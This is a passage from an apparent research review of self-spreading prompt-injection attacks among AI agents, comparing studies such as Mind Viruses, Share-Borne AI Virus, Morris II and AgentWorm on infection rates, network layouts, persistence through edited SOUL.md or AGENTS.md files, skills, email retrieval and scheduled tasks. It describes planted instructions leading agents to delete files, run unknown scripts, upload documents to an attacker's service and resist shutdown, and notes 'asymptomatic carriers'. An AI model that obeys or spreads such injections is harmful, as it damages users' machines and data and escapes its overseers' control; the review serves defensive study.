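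One of those files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character and goals. The software inserts it into the system prompt at the start of every session, and the agent can edit it. Most agents began with the standard version from OpenClaw.

If every infected agent met several others, there would soon be too many meetings to simulate. The experimenters instead ran the same number of meetings at each hop, divided evenly among the agents infected at the previous hop. The share of meetings that caused an infection estimates q, the chance that one infected agent infects one contact. It does not measure hop survival, which also depends on how many contacts each agent has.

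The design is weak when few meetings succeed, because one unusual version of the message can then shape everything that follows. If only one of six meetings succeeds, all six meetings at the next hop start from the files of the agent infected in that meeting. Because only successful versions continue, a steady infection rate also partly reflects the loss of versions that spread badly.

### When the message spreads but its meaning fades

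For the beliefs, the experimenters scored two things separately over up to ten hops. They scored whether an agent's files contained something it would probably pass on, even if that no longer resembled the original belief. They also scored whether the agent held the belief, by letting it look through its files and then asking an indirect question, such as how to shut down a fleet of outdated AI agents smoothly. A judge scored the answer 0, 1 or 2, and an agent that objected to the shutdown on moral grounds could score 2.

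For some starting texts, the belief score fell from hop to hop while the infection rate did not. One chain began with an appeal for AI rights, but later agents passed on only the idea of a chain of minds that treat one another as real. Another began with the claim that agents depend on American technology, but later agents said only that they depended on the Linux system they ran on.

*Mind Viruses* gives two reasons for this drift. Agents often merged the message with the standard text in SOUL.md, which tells them to be helpful and resourceful. They also reworded the message, usually in a form that other agents would accept more easily. Some messages avoided most of the drift by getting agents to copy them exactly, and these kept their infection rate.

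Prompts from the team test also drifted when the experimenters tried them in the chain. The prompts for AI supremacy and German dominance failed at the first hop, and the whale prompt rarely lasted more than a few hops. The prompts for AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance lasted all ten hops, but agents' belief scores were low and tended to fall.

A single infection score would hide this. Suppose 12 of 20 meetings succeed at both the first hop and the tenth, while the average belief score drops from 1.8 to 0.3. The agents would still be spreading a message, but it would no longer do what the attacker wanted. Someone who searched the agents' files for the original belief would wrongly conclude that the outbreak was over, while someone who counted infected agents would wrongly conclude that the attacker still controlled them.

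Agents that can pass a message on but no longer hold the attacker's goal are neither goal-infected nor fully infected in the sense used in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. They may be harmless, but they still take up other agents' time, and their message may change again.

### Texts that ask for an action

*Mind Viruses* also tested four texts that each instructed agents to take a specific action and then pass the text on. The actions were creating a file promoting an invented cryptocurrency, making a hidden change to the tool that records code edits, deleting files from the user's home directory, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four texts spread through the chain with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the average infection rate stayed roughly constant after a small drop at the second hop. The agents didn't always perform the action as instructed, particularly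 with the installation script, because some inspected it first. A text requesting the user's secrets never spread with Claude Haiku 4.5, despite repeated attempts to improve it.

Where an agent stored the text strongly affected whether the next agent became infected. The table shows the outcomes of meetings by type of infected agent. The first row is the agent that the experimenters infected by hand.

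| Infected agent | Infected the other agent | Did not pass the text on | Other agent did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Text saved in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Text saved in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents with the text in SOUL.md passed it on in 77% of meetings, and the target accepted it in about 71% of those. Agents with the text in another file passed it on in 31% of meetings, and the target accepted it in about 55% of those. Most of the difference in spread therefore came from how often agents passed the text on. An agent usually acts on the text when it is in its system prompt, but often never notices it when it is in a file the agent has to open.

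Of the agents infected along the way, 88% had the text in SOUL.md, so the average success rate was:

0.88 × 55% + 0.12 × 17% = 50%

At that rate, an outbreak would grow if each infected agent met more than two clean ones. The starting agent's 61% would give a slightly higher estimate of spread, because the experimenters had put the text in the most effective place and that agent almost always passed it on.

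Results varied widely between models, and capability alone did not explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text even when the experimenters had put it in SOUL.md. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less when its SOUL.md was empty. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the AI supremacy belief in the team test, was about as easy to infect with the action texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

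Agents with no task or an undefined character were easier to infect. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, mostly because infected agents focused on the work and did not mention the text. When the software described the meeting as part of a social network, agents trusted messages less and infection fell substantially.

The experimenters then ran each of the four action texts for 20 hops, with 20 meetings per hop, and erased everything except SOUL.md between sessions. All four texts survived. The experimenters measured change by the share of six-word sequences in an agent's version that also appeared in the original. Changes to the code-tool and file-deletion texts mostly died out, while changes to the other two accumulated. In a further test of 50 meetings per version, some altered versions infected more agents than the originals had, so mutation can make a text more infectious as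 well as weaken it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the experimenters compared several versions, and the best of several will usually look better than it is.

### Why the study calls the risk limited

*Mind Viruses* concludes that the risk is "real but currently limited". The experiments support the claim that it is real, because agents persuaded others to adopt ideas and actions, and newly infected agents sometimes persuaded others in turn after losing all memory of the conversation in which they were infected.

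These experiments are weaker evidence of how often such spread would happen in ordinary use. The experimenters infected the first agent by hand, so the results don't measure the chance that an outside page or message would infect it. They then tested texts that had been selected over many rounds for how well they spread. Most of the work used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because those models were easier to infect than others. Conditions were also unusually good for spreading ideas. The agents started with little to do and another agent already connected, and they could edit part of their own system prompt. Each team had only six members, and each run was short.

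The spread nearly stopped when the experimenters made the setting more like a public network by building a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, where infected agents had to spread the text through posts. Some posts infected one reader, but that reader's own post was always too diluted to infect another. This was true even with a harmless text and with agents that had an empty SOUL.md. Only a script that rewrote the agent's files directly, without having to persuade the agent, partly succeeded. The copy had few users and no new posts appeared while an agent was reading, so this is weak evidence about a network with thousands of active agents.

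The study also argues that attackers often have easier options. In a team that shares one computer, compromising a single agent gives access to the machine, and on a public network, an attacker can flood the site with posts. Self-spreading text would be more useful inside a company, where the agent with access to payments might be several steps from any agent that reads outside material. The two-hop team test is the closest match to that situation, and most attempts in it failed. A short warning about self-spreading ideas also stopped the action texts almost completely, although an operator has to add it.

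### How the layout of a network affects spread

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, tested how easily an instruction could cross such a network. They arranged agents in five layouts, using three agent frameworks and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1). The attacker planted an instruction in a web page or file that an outer agent would read, and succeeded if an inner agent with greater permissions carried it out. Beforehand, the attacker questioned the system to work out its layout and adapted the planted text to the best route, so the results apply to a capable and persistent attacker.

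The attacks succeeded in 40 to 78% of cases, depending on the configuration. On average, the outer agent passed on the instruction about 76% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded about 58% of the time. So roughly three-quarters of the instructions the outer agent passed on reached their target and worked.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure. They planted a claim with one agent and recorded what share of the agents were repeating or relying on it at the end. The table compares the two sets of results. The figures for Liang and colleagues are averages over all frameworks, models and types of instruction.

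| Layout | Attacks that reached their target (Liang and colleagues) | Agents that adopted the claim (Xie and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Star: one central agent linked to the rest | 64% | 100% |
| Tree | 61% | – |
| Ring | 57% | – |
| Chain | 54% | 92% |
| Chain with sideways links | – | 82% |
| Mesh: most agents linked to several others | 51% | 98% |

The star had the highest success rate in both studies, because its centre is one step from every other agent. The results differ for the mesh, which had the lowest success rate for attacks but nearly the highest for the planted claim. An attack had to reach one particular agent with its instruction intact, and in a mesh that agent also receives messages from others that have not seen the instruction. The claim could take any route to any agent. Layout mattered no more than the choice of model. In Liang and colleagues' results, the average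 success rate ranged from 50% for GPT-4o to 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a slightly wider gap than the one between the mesh and the star.

Xie and colleagues fitted a model that helps explain how a claim can cover a mesh even when individual messages persuade few agents. Each neighbour that has adopted the claim has a chance β of persuading an agent in a given round. With m such neighbours, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

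1 − (1 − β)^m

The estimated chance that a neighbour that had adopted the claim would pass it to an agent in a given round, β, was 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the mesh. But an agent in the mesh with four such neighbours would have an 84% chance of adopting the claim in the next round, almost as high as the 92% for an agent in the chain with one. This calculation assumes that the neighbours' attempts are independent, which is doubtful if they are all repeating the same message.

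Dense networks can also protect agents when each has its own evidence. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the same facts about a person and had them predict things such as whether the person earned more than $50,000. The researchers replaced the answers of one or more agents with an openly sexist answer and explanation, then compared the other agents' decisions with those in matching runs without the replacement. The experiment measures the spread of a biased judgement, so its rates may not apply to injected instructions.

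With the model Qwen3-8B, replacing the first answer in a chain changed about 25% of the next agent's decisions. In a mesh or a fully connected group, replacing up to three of the five agents' answers had little effect, apparently because the agents also saw unbiased answers and could return to the evidence. In a star, replacing the central agent's answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions. Replacing up to three outer agents' answers changed almost none of the central agent's decisions, and replacing all four changed about 13.5%.

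Outer agents had far more influence in the attacks by Liang and colleagues, which also began at the edge of a star network. One likely reason is that their central agent was coordinating a job and had to pass on what the others found, whereas the central agent in *Corrupting Ties* could weigh four opinions against evidence it had already seen. Both networks were stars, so the pattern of connections alone isn't enough to predict how far a message will travel.

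Agents that changed their decisions did not always move towards the planted bias. Agents running on Gemma-4-12B changed many answers in chains without favouring either direction, and those running on Gemma-4-26B tended to move away from the bias. As with the fading beliefs in *Mind Viruses*, counting the agents a message affected did not show whether they had accepted it.

Rewording sometimes made the bias more effective. Chataigner and colleagues also tested a ring in which the first agent decided again after hearing from the fifth. When they replaced the fifth agent's answer with a biased one, the first agent changed about 14% of its final decisions. When they replaced the fourth agent's answer instead, so that the fifth restated the bias in its own words, the first agent changed about 28%. They suggest that agents recognise blatant bias more easily than a paraphrase of it. If injected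 instructions behave the same way, an agent that rewords one could weaken its content but remove the signs that would have led the next agent to reject it.

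## Experiments on documents and email passed between separate assistants

Assistants that work for different people usually can't message each other, but an injected instruction can still travel between them in the email and files that their users exchange every day and ask the assistants to read.

### Morris II, an email worm from 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, measured this kind of spread with a simulated email worm named Morris II, after the 1988 internet worm. Each user's assistant kept a searchable store of all their email. To help write a new email, the assistant retrieved the stored emails most similar to the subject or draft and gave them to the model as background. If a poisoned email was among them, the model could copy the poisoned text into the new message, along with contact details and other private information from the retrieved emails. The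 recipient's assistant then stored that message too.

The model wrote the text but did not choose the recipient, so the private information went to whoever the user was already writing to, and never back to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues write that the attacker's aim is to embarrass the users.

Cohen and colleagues built the assistants' email stores from a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron, taking 100 emails from each of 20 employees, and ran the assistants on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In 3,000 trials, the assistants replied to emails, expanded drafts or wrote new messages from a subject line. When they retrieved 20 emails at a time, the combined rate for retrieving the worm, copying it and leaking some data was about 20% for replies and expanded drafts. The rate was lower for messages written from a subject line, which had less in common with the poisoned email. The researchers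 conclude that the worm would reach a new user about once every five emails.

But each mailbox held only about 100 emails, so the assistant was retrieving a fifth of them. In a mailbox of 10,000, the poisoned email would have to be among the closest 0.2% to be retrieved. On the other hand, Cohen and colleagues counted only exact copies, and an altered copy might still have worked.

A second test followed the worm for 20 hops. Cohen and colleagues put the 20 employees in 50 random orders and had each employee's assistant write one email to the next employee, for 1,000 emails. They gave the model the poisoned email every time, so the test measured only copying, not retrieval. The worm's text and some stolen data survived in more than 90% of chains up to the 11th hop. By the 20th hop, the figure fell to between 40 and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the context. With ten emails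 in the context, the figure stayed near 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the decline to randomness in the model's output. But if every hop had carried the same risk, survival of 90% at hop 11 would imply about 83% at hop 20:

0.90^(20/11) = 0.83

Copies were therefore failing faster late in the chain, perhaps because each email carried more accumulated text than the last.

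With retrieval included, a single email passed on the worm only about 20% of the time. But if each email succeeded independently, the chance that at least one of ten would pass it on is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later version of the work that appeared at the security conference ACM CCS, reported that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. At a 20% success rate, that would take about 100 emails to different people.

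Zhang and colleagues dismiss earlier worms such as Morris II as single-hop attacks in toy sandboxes, and say they stop spreading once the poisoned text drops out of the retrieved context. "Single-hop" is an unfair description of Morris II, which was tested over 20 hops, but they are right that the worm depends on retrieval.

All the models in these tests are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but newer models can still copy an injection. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade-press report, says that in June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, OpenAI found injections that copied themselves through simulated email, files and Slack messages. The vulnerable models were based on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. In the simplest case, an email got the assistant to quote the whole message in its reply, which carried the injection with it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating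 Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) says that OpenAI observed no impact outside simulated tool calls.

### From document to memory to document

Morris II relied on software that stored every email automatically. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each assistant has a private memory and decides what to save. The cycle begins when a user asks an assistant to read a poisoned document. The assistant saves the attacker's goal, along with instructions for passing it on. Later the user asks for an unrelated document, such as a handover note, and the assistant writes both into it. The user sends the document to a colleague, whose assistant reads it and saves the same goal and instructions.

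In the main version of the attack, the attacker also runs an outside service. Infected assistants send it the documents they write. The service inserts a clean copy of the attack and returns the documents, and the assistants keep the returned versions. The main results all depend on this service, so they don't show how well assistants copy the attack on their own.

The experimenters built 36 test workflows, each with 3 to 12 people and lasting 10 to 20 time steps. Some were set in workplaces, such as customer support and healthcare, and others in private life, such as planning a party. A fixed schedule determined who asked their assistant to read, write or edit which file, and when. Every assistant in a run used the same model and the OpenClaw software with its default memory file. One assistant received one poisoned document, and everything else started clean.

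The attacker's goals ranged from planting a false belief that the user prefers a certain soft drink to planting an instruction to keep running the attacker's software. For each model, the experimenters tuned the attack's wording on 12 development workflows, then left it unchanged for the test, which used different goals and workflows.

The workflows favoured spread in one respect. The experimenters generated several candidates for each slot, chose among them partly for longer sharing chains, and required that information from the first document could eventually reach every person. In a real office, many people may never read anything derived from a given file.

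### Results for four models

The table gives average results, in percent, from two runs of each workflow. The last column is the probability of reaching the next hop, corrected for runs that ended too early.

| Model | Assistants with the goal | Assistants fully infected | Runs reaching hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Corrected chance of another hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | 32 | 80 | 57 | 40 | 24 | 71 |
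| Kimi-K2.6 | 47 | 37 | 78 | 67 | 61 | 44 | 84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85 | 73 | 99 | 92 | 88 | 61 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98 | 71 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 76 | 98 |

The compromised input passed the first hop easily with every model. The models differed more at later hops, and by hop 4 DeepSeek-V4-Pro had three times as many surviving chains as Luna. After the correction, an estimated 85% of DeepSeek's chains and 73% of GPT-OSS-120B's would survive to hop 7.

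DeepSeek also had the widest gap between goal infection and full infection. Its assistants nearly always kept the attacker's goal but often reworded the instruction for passing it on, sometimes so much that the judge no longer counted it as able to spread.

The experimenters reran each workflow once with only security-critical goals, such as weakening a firewall or falsifying a financial record. The share of assistants with the goal fell from 38 to 27% for Luna and from 47 to 32% for Kimi, but by only 2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 7 for DeepSeek. Long chains became much rarer with every model. For example, the share of runs reaching hop 4 fell from 76 to 39% with DeepSeek and from 24 to 8% with Luna. The experimenters state that every measure was equal or lower for these goals, but in their own figures full infection rose from 73 to 80% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 71 to 89% for DeepSeek.

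### Encounter and conversion

*Share-Borne AI Virus* splits the risk of a single read into two parts. Encounter is the chance that a clean assistant's next document carries the attack. Conversion is the chance that the assistant adopts the goal after reading such a document:

Pr(infection from one read) = encounter × conversion

Conversion was 69% for Luna, 76% for Kimi, 94% for GPT-OSS-120B and 100% for DeepSeek. Encounter was much lower, from 18 to 55% across the models. At the lowest value of each, one read would infect a clean assistant about 12% of the time. Raising conversion to 100% would increase this rate only to 18%, while raising encounter to 55% would increase it to 38%.

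The study attributes the lower encounter rates to infected assistants leaving the attack out of some of the documents they wrote. Assistants almost never lost the attack once they had saved it. The experimenters followed 1,473 infected assistants for up to 15 time steps and found no measurable decline in the goal or the instruction. But only 69% of the documents those assistants wrote contained the goal. The figure was 83 to 86% for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek, and about half that for Luna and Kimi. *Mind Viruses* found a similar bottleneck in direct conversations, where agents that had the text in an ordinary file usually didn't mention it.

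The study infers that after the first infection, spread depends mainly on how often assistants encounter infected documents, not on how well a model resists the attack at each read. This understates the model's role. All four models faced the same schedule of reads, so the threefold range in how often they encountered infected documents must come largely from how the models behaved. A model that refuses to save the attack, or leaves it out of what it writes, also protects later readers because they encounter fewer infected documents.

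The share of infected assistants varied little by setting, from 62% in healthcare to 69% in software engineering across all models. It did not rise steadily with the amount of work, and the size and density of the sharing network did not predict it either. Individual workflows varied much more. With Luna and Kimi, the attack infected no assistants in some workflows and all of them in others with the same level of activity, so a company couldn't use the average to predict the outcome in one team.

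### Thirty assistants and three poisoned documents

The 36 workflows were too short to show where long chains would end, so the experimenters built three larger ones, each with 30 people in overlapping social circles and up to 60 time steps. These runs began with three poisoned documents, held by three different assistants. The study's conclusion attributes infection of 60 to 100% of assistants to a single poisoned document, but those figures come from these runs, which started with three.

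In the table, R is the reproduction number. The dispersion k measures how unevenly infections are distributed among assistants. A smaller k means that a few assistants account for a larger share of infections.

| Model | Assistants reached | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.3 | 0.9 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
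| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 |

The longest chains reached hop 8. R, the average number of other assistants that each infected assistant infected, was above one early in a run and fell below one as clean assistants ran out. Assistants infected late also had less time to infect others, which lowers the later value of R.

These estimates rest on three runs per model and only 19 to 30 early infections each. Kimi's high value owes much to one assistant that infected 19 others. Without it, the remaining 24 early cases would average about 1.4, in line with the other models:

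(25 × 2.12 − 19) / 24 = 1.4

The experimenters also designed the workflows so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially infect every assistant. They placed 65 to 80% of assistants within three hops of a starting point and gave the attack at least two documents through which to reach each one. An early R above one therefore partly results from the schedule. With fewer shared files, the same models might have produced an R below one.

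### The assistants and documents that spread it most

Of the 318 infected assistants in the 12 large runs, 53% infected no one, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the infections that the experimenters could trace. Epidemiologists call this pattern superspreading and measure it with a dispersion parameter, k, which is lower when fewer cases cause most of the infections. Estimates of k for SARS and COVID-19 lie between about 0.1 and 0.6.

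Some of this unevenness would occur by chance. Only 286 of the infected assistants were not original holders of a poisoned document, so the average was at most 286/318, or 0.9 infections per assistant. If every assistant were equally infectious and infections fell at random, about 41% would still infect no one:

e^(−0.9) = 0.41

The observed 53% is only moderately higher. The extreme cases are better evidence of superspreading, because three assistants directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others, which would almost never happen by chance at that average. Each of the three was the most widely read assistant in its run. Luna showed no superspreading, and none of its assistants infected more than three others.

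Being widely read did not make an assistant easier to infect. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the widely read ones and 92% of the others eventually became infected. The widely read ones tended to become infected sooner because the schedule gave them earlier turns, and they then had more readers to infect.

A single document could keep spreading an infection long after an assistant wrote it. In one DeepSeek run, a document that an assistant wrote at step 5 directly infected 14 others over the next 41 steps. Including the assistants that those 14 went on to infect, the document accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Most infections happened sooner, and the median delay between an assistant writing a document and that document infecting a reader was three steps.

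In another DeepSeek run, an assistant read its poisoned document but did not adopt the goal. The document stayed in circulation, and three other assistants later read it and became infected. These three and the assistants infected downstream of them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 infections. Wiping an infected assistant's memory may also achieve little if the assistant can reread infected files.

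An outbreak could also resume after a long pause. In a GPT-OSS-120B run, the chain of infections from one poisoned document stalled for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants. This raises some doubt about the corrected probabilities for the small workflows, which treat a chain as over if it goes more than three steps without a new hop. Those workflows lasted only 10 to 20 steps, so long gaps had little chance of appearing in the data behind that rule. The gaps aren't directly comparable, because an assistant in the large workflows acted only about once every nine or ten steps, compared with every two to six in the small ones. Still, some chains counted as finished may have been able to continue once another assistant read the infected content, in which case the estimates for Luna and Kimi are too low.

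### Without the outside service

The outside service repairs the attack at every hop, so errors don't build up from one assistant to the next. It also gives the attacker a copy of the documents. With every model, 96 to 100% of infected assistants sent the service at least one document. The attack needs the assistant to be able to contact an unfamiliar outside address, which OpenClaw allows by default.

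*Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that the assistant does the copying and the service only repairs the copy. In one log, an assistant told to summarize support tickets added the attacker's goal and the upload instruction to its draft before it contacted the service. It then read the returned file and accepted it because the added text matched its memory. This shows that the assistant's memory has to be infected first, but not that the chain would continue without the service's repairs.

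The experimenters separately tested the attack without the service, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 30 workflows with two runs each. In this setup, an assistant had to remember the whole attack and write it out again in each new document. The attack fully infected at least one assistant in only 38% of runs. It reached hop 2 in 30% of runs, hop 3 in 12% and hop 4 in 5%. On average, it fully infected 21% of assistants.

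Most of the loss came from assistants leaving the attack out. When assistants had the full attack in memory, 32% of the documents they wrote omitted it at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. Documents that included the attack repeated the instruction for passing it on word for word in 72 to 80% of cases. The figures for later hops are rough, since only 14 infected documents came from the second hop and five from the third.

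Once a chain had started, its corrected chance of reaching another hop was 73%, close to Luna's 71% with the service. But the experimenters never ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the service or any of the four main models without it, so they can't separate the effect of the service from that of the model. They also recorded only full infection in this test, while Luna's 71% is for the goal alone.

The attack was most successful in settings that produce formal briefings. It reached hop 2 in five of ten healthcare runs and one of ten personal-productivity runs. The study suggests that the attack's text fits naturally into structured documents. This is plausible, but a difference of four runs is weak evidence.

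The experimenters call these rates a lower bound because they put little effort into improving this version. They searched through several rounds of wording changes, but none did better than the starting version, so they used that. A longer search might well find a stronger attack. For now, the evidence for long chains comes from attacks with outside help.

### What it cost to find a working attack

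For the main version, an AI agent proposed wordings, tested them on the development workflows and revised them, and people stepped in when it stalled. The search for each model continued until a wording reached hop 2 in more than half of its runs. The table shows how much testing this took. Its costs cover only calls to the model under attack, not the searching agent or the people supervising it.

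| Model | Development runs | Runs that reached hop 2 | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 109 | 100 | $1.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 372 | 250 | $33.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 932 | 369 | $89.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,002 | 504 | $198.58 |
| Grok 4.6 (unfinished) | 571 | 77 | $58.97 |

Luna took about 37 times as many runs as GPT-OSS-120B. Some of DeepSeek's total is due to a different problem. The same wording gave inconsistent results across the companies hosting the model.

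The stopping rule affects how to read the main results. Luna's attack reached hop 2 in 57% of test runs, not far above the threshold for ending the search. A longer search might have raised that figure, so it reflects both the model and the attack the experimenters accepted. An attacker who reused wording tuned for another model would probably do worse.

The experimenters stopped the search on Grok 4.6 to save money when about 20% of runs were reaching hop 2. They expect that a longer search would have succeeded, because Luna's rate was about 10% after a similar number of runs and stayed near zero for roughly another 1,500 before climbing. They conclude that greater resistance makes an attack more expensive but does not rule it out. Their evidence is one resistant model, Luna, whose rate eventually climbed, and Grok's rate had levelled off when the search ended. They did not test the strongest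 assistants available, so whether such a search would succeed against them at a practical cost is unknown.

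## Self-spreading attacks tested on working agent software

Some researchers test self-spreading attacks on released agent software because many of its features can hold or pass on an injected instruction. The software loads certain files whenever it starts, accepts add-on packages, runs on a schedule and takes part in group chats. Without released software, experimenters have to build these features or leave them out.

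### What comes with the default settings

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Each agent has a working folder with a few plain-text files. According to the *Agent runtime* page of OpenClaw's documentation, the system prompt of each new session includes SOUL.md, the character file from the *Mind Viruses* tests; AGENTS.md, which holds the agent's operating instructions; and MEMORY.md, its long-term memory. The agent can edit all three. If a stranger's message persuades it to add a line to AGENTS.md, the next session's system prompt will include that line among the agent's operating instructions.

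OpenClaw calls its add-on packages skills. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a skill as a short instruction file, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent can install from a public marketplace. An agent that installs a skill keeps instructions written by someone its user may not know.

Scheduled tasks let the agent work while its user is away. As of April 2026, OpenClaw normally ran the agent every 30 minutes with an instruction to read a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly.

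OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that, by default, the agent runs commands on the host machine without asking the user, and that sandboxing, which would confine them to an isolated environment, is off. OpenClaw justifies these settings by saying that the default product is a personal assistant for one trusted person. In March 2026, China's national computer emergency response team called the default security settings "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026).

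### The AgentWorm trials

For *AgentWorm*, Zhang and colleagues ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one computer. The copies shared no files and could communicate only through a relay that stood in for apps such as Telegram and Discord. The experimenters infected one agent by editing its AGENTS.md file, then let it talk to a clean agent with no person taking part. The infected agent had up to three attempts to infect the clean one, each lasting up to eight turns.

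The infected agent could pass on the attack by pointing the other agent to a web page, recommending a skill or sending the text in a chat message. The harmful command either collected information about the computer, used up its resources or fetched further orders from the attacker. With 50 trials of each combination on each of five models, there were:

3 routes × 3 commands × 50 × 5 = 2,250 trials

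A trial counted as a success only if the attack persisted, executed and propagated. To test persistence, the experimenters searched the victim's AGENTS.md for keywords from the attack. To test execution, they restarted the agent and looked for a file that the harmful command would create. To test propagation, they gave the agent a routine request in a new channel and checked whether its reply contained the attack. The last check shows that the victim sent the attack on, but not that another agent adopted it.

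Across all five models, 63% of trials succeeded. The table gives the rates for four of them, in percent.

| Route | Minimax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 66 | 73 | 39 | 37 |
| Add-on package | 91 | 89 | 90 | 53 |
| Chat message | 96 | 71 | 39 | 31 |
| All routes | 84 | 78 | 56 | 40 |

Add-on packages were the most successful route, at 82% across the five models, while web pages and chat messages averaged a little over half. The difference was clearest in GLM-5, which resisted most attacks from web pages and chat messages but accepted nine in ten from packages. But the experimenters had preinstalled some skill packages, so the 82% may leave out some of what an attacker would need to succeed in practice. It also doesn't measure how often agents install malicious packages from a marketplace.

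Success rates for the three harmful commands differed widely in some combinations of model and delivery route. An earlier version of the paper concluded that success did not depend on the command, because the average rates for the three were fairly close, at 59 to 71%. But when the attack reached GLM-5 by chat message, the information-gathering command succeeded in 62% of trials and the command to fetch further orders in only 16%. When it reached Minimax-M2.5 through a web page, the command to fetch orders succeeded in 90% of trials and the command to use up resources in 42%.

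The same version of the paper also argued that repeated conversation wears down a model's caution. Allowing three attempts instead of one did raise DeepSeek's rate from 54 to 78%. But three independent attempts at 54% would have done even better:

1 − 0.46³ = 0.90

The extra chances alone could account for the gain. GLM-5 rose only from 48% to 56%, which suggests it tended to reject the same attacks each time. Many of the failures with DeepSeek and Minimax came from badly formatted output, not refusals, so they may disappear as models improve.

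### Agents that refuse the command but pass on the attack

The three checks sometimes gave different results. The table's last column is the difference between the two columns before it, because the experimenters tested the command only in agents that had saved the attack. All figures are percentages of trials.

| Model | Saved the attack | Ran the command | Passed the attack on | Did all three | Passed it on without running the command |
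|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96 | 89 | 95 | 84 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92 | 85 | 89 | 78 | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 64 | 61 | 63 | 56 | 7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65 | 48 | 55 | 40 | 15 |

More than a quarter of the Kimi agents that spread the attack (15 of every 55) never ran its command. Kimi often accepted the change to its configuration but blocked the command after a restart. The instruction for spreading asked only for some extra text in ordinary replies, so the model was less likely to refuse it. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". The owner of one would find no damage on its computer, but the agent would keep exposing other agents that might run the command.

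Blocking the command from outside the model also leaves the attack able to spread. When Zhang and colleagues restricted which commands the agents could run, execution fell to zero, but the attack still spread in 70% of trials, compared with 76% before the restriction.

The search of AGENTS.md also seems to have missed some infections. With Minimax, 89 + 95 − 84 = 100% of agents ran the command, passed on the attack or did both, but the search found the saved attack in only 96%. The gap is also about four points for DeepSeek and GLM-5. Perhaps those agents had reworded the text so that the keywords no longer matched, or had kept it in a skill's own file. Either way, cleaning up by searching AGENTS.md for the same keywords would miss a few agents that spread the attack.

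### Restarts and scheduled wake-ups

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times. The attack was still in the configuration file after the fifth restart in all 90 trials, and its command ran again at 78 to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks could persist through scheduled tasks and memory in Nanobot, a small open-source agent program that works much like OpenClaw. They studied one agent at a time, so their results concern persistence, not spread between agents. In each attack, the agent read a single poisoned item, such as an email, and the attacker did nothing more. Thirty attacks were designed to make the agent add a task to its own schedule, and 36 were designed to leave a note in its memory. The researchers then started five fresh sessions, using either a scheduled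 wake-up or a user request on a related topic.

The table gives percentages of all attacks, including those that failed to plant anything.

| Model | Planted in schedule | Acted on at 1st wake-up | At 5th | Planted in memory | Acted on in 1st session | In 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 17 | 17 |
| GLM-5 | 40 | 37 | 33 | 25 | 11 | 11 |
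| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60 | 57 | 50 | 47 | 31 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 77 | 70 | 67 | 44 | 42 |

The models differed greatly in whether they planted the task in the schedule, but once it was there they nearly always carried it out. For GPT-5.4, the evidence for this is a single planted task. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes would run a scheduled task 48 times a day. The models followed memory notes less consistently, mainly because GLM-5 asked the user to confirm before contacting unfamiliar outside addresses and skipped the action if nobody did.

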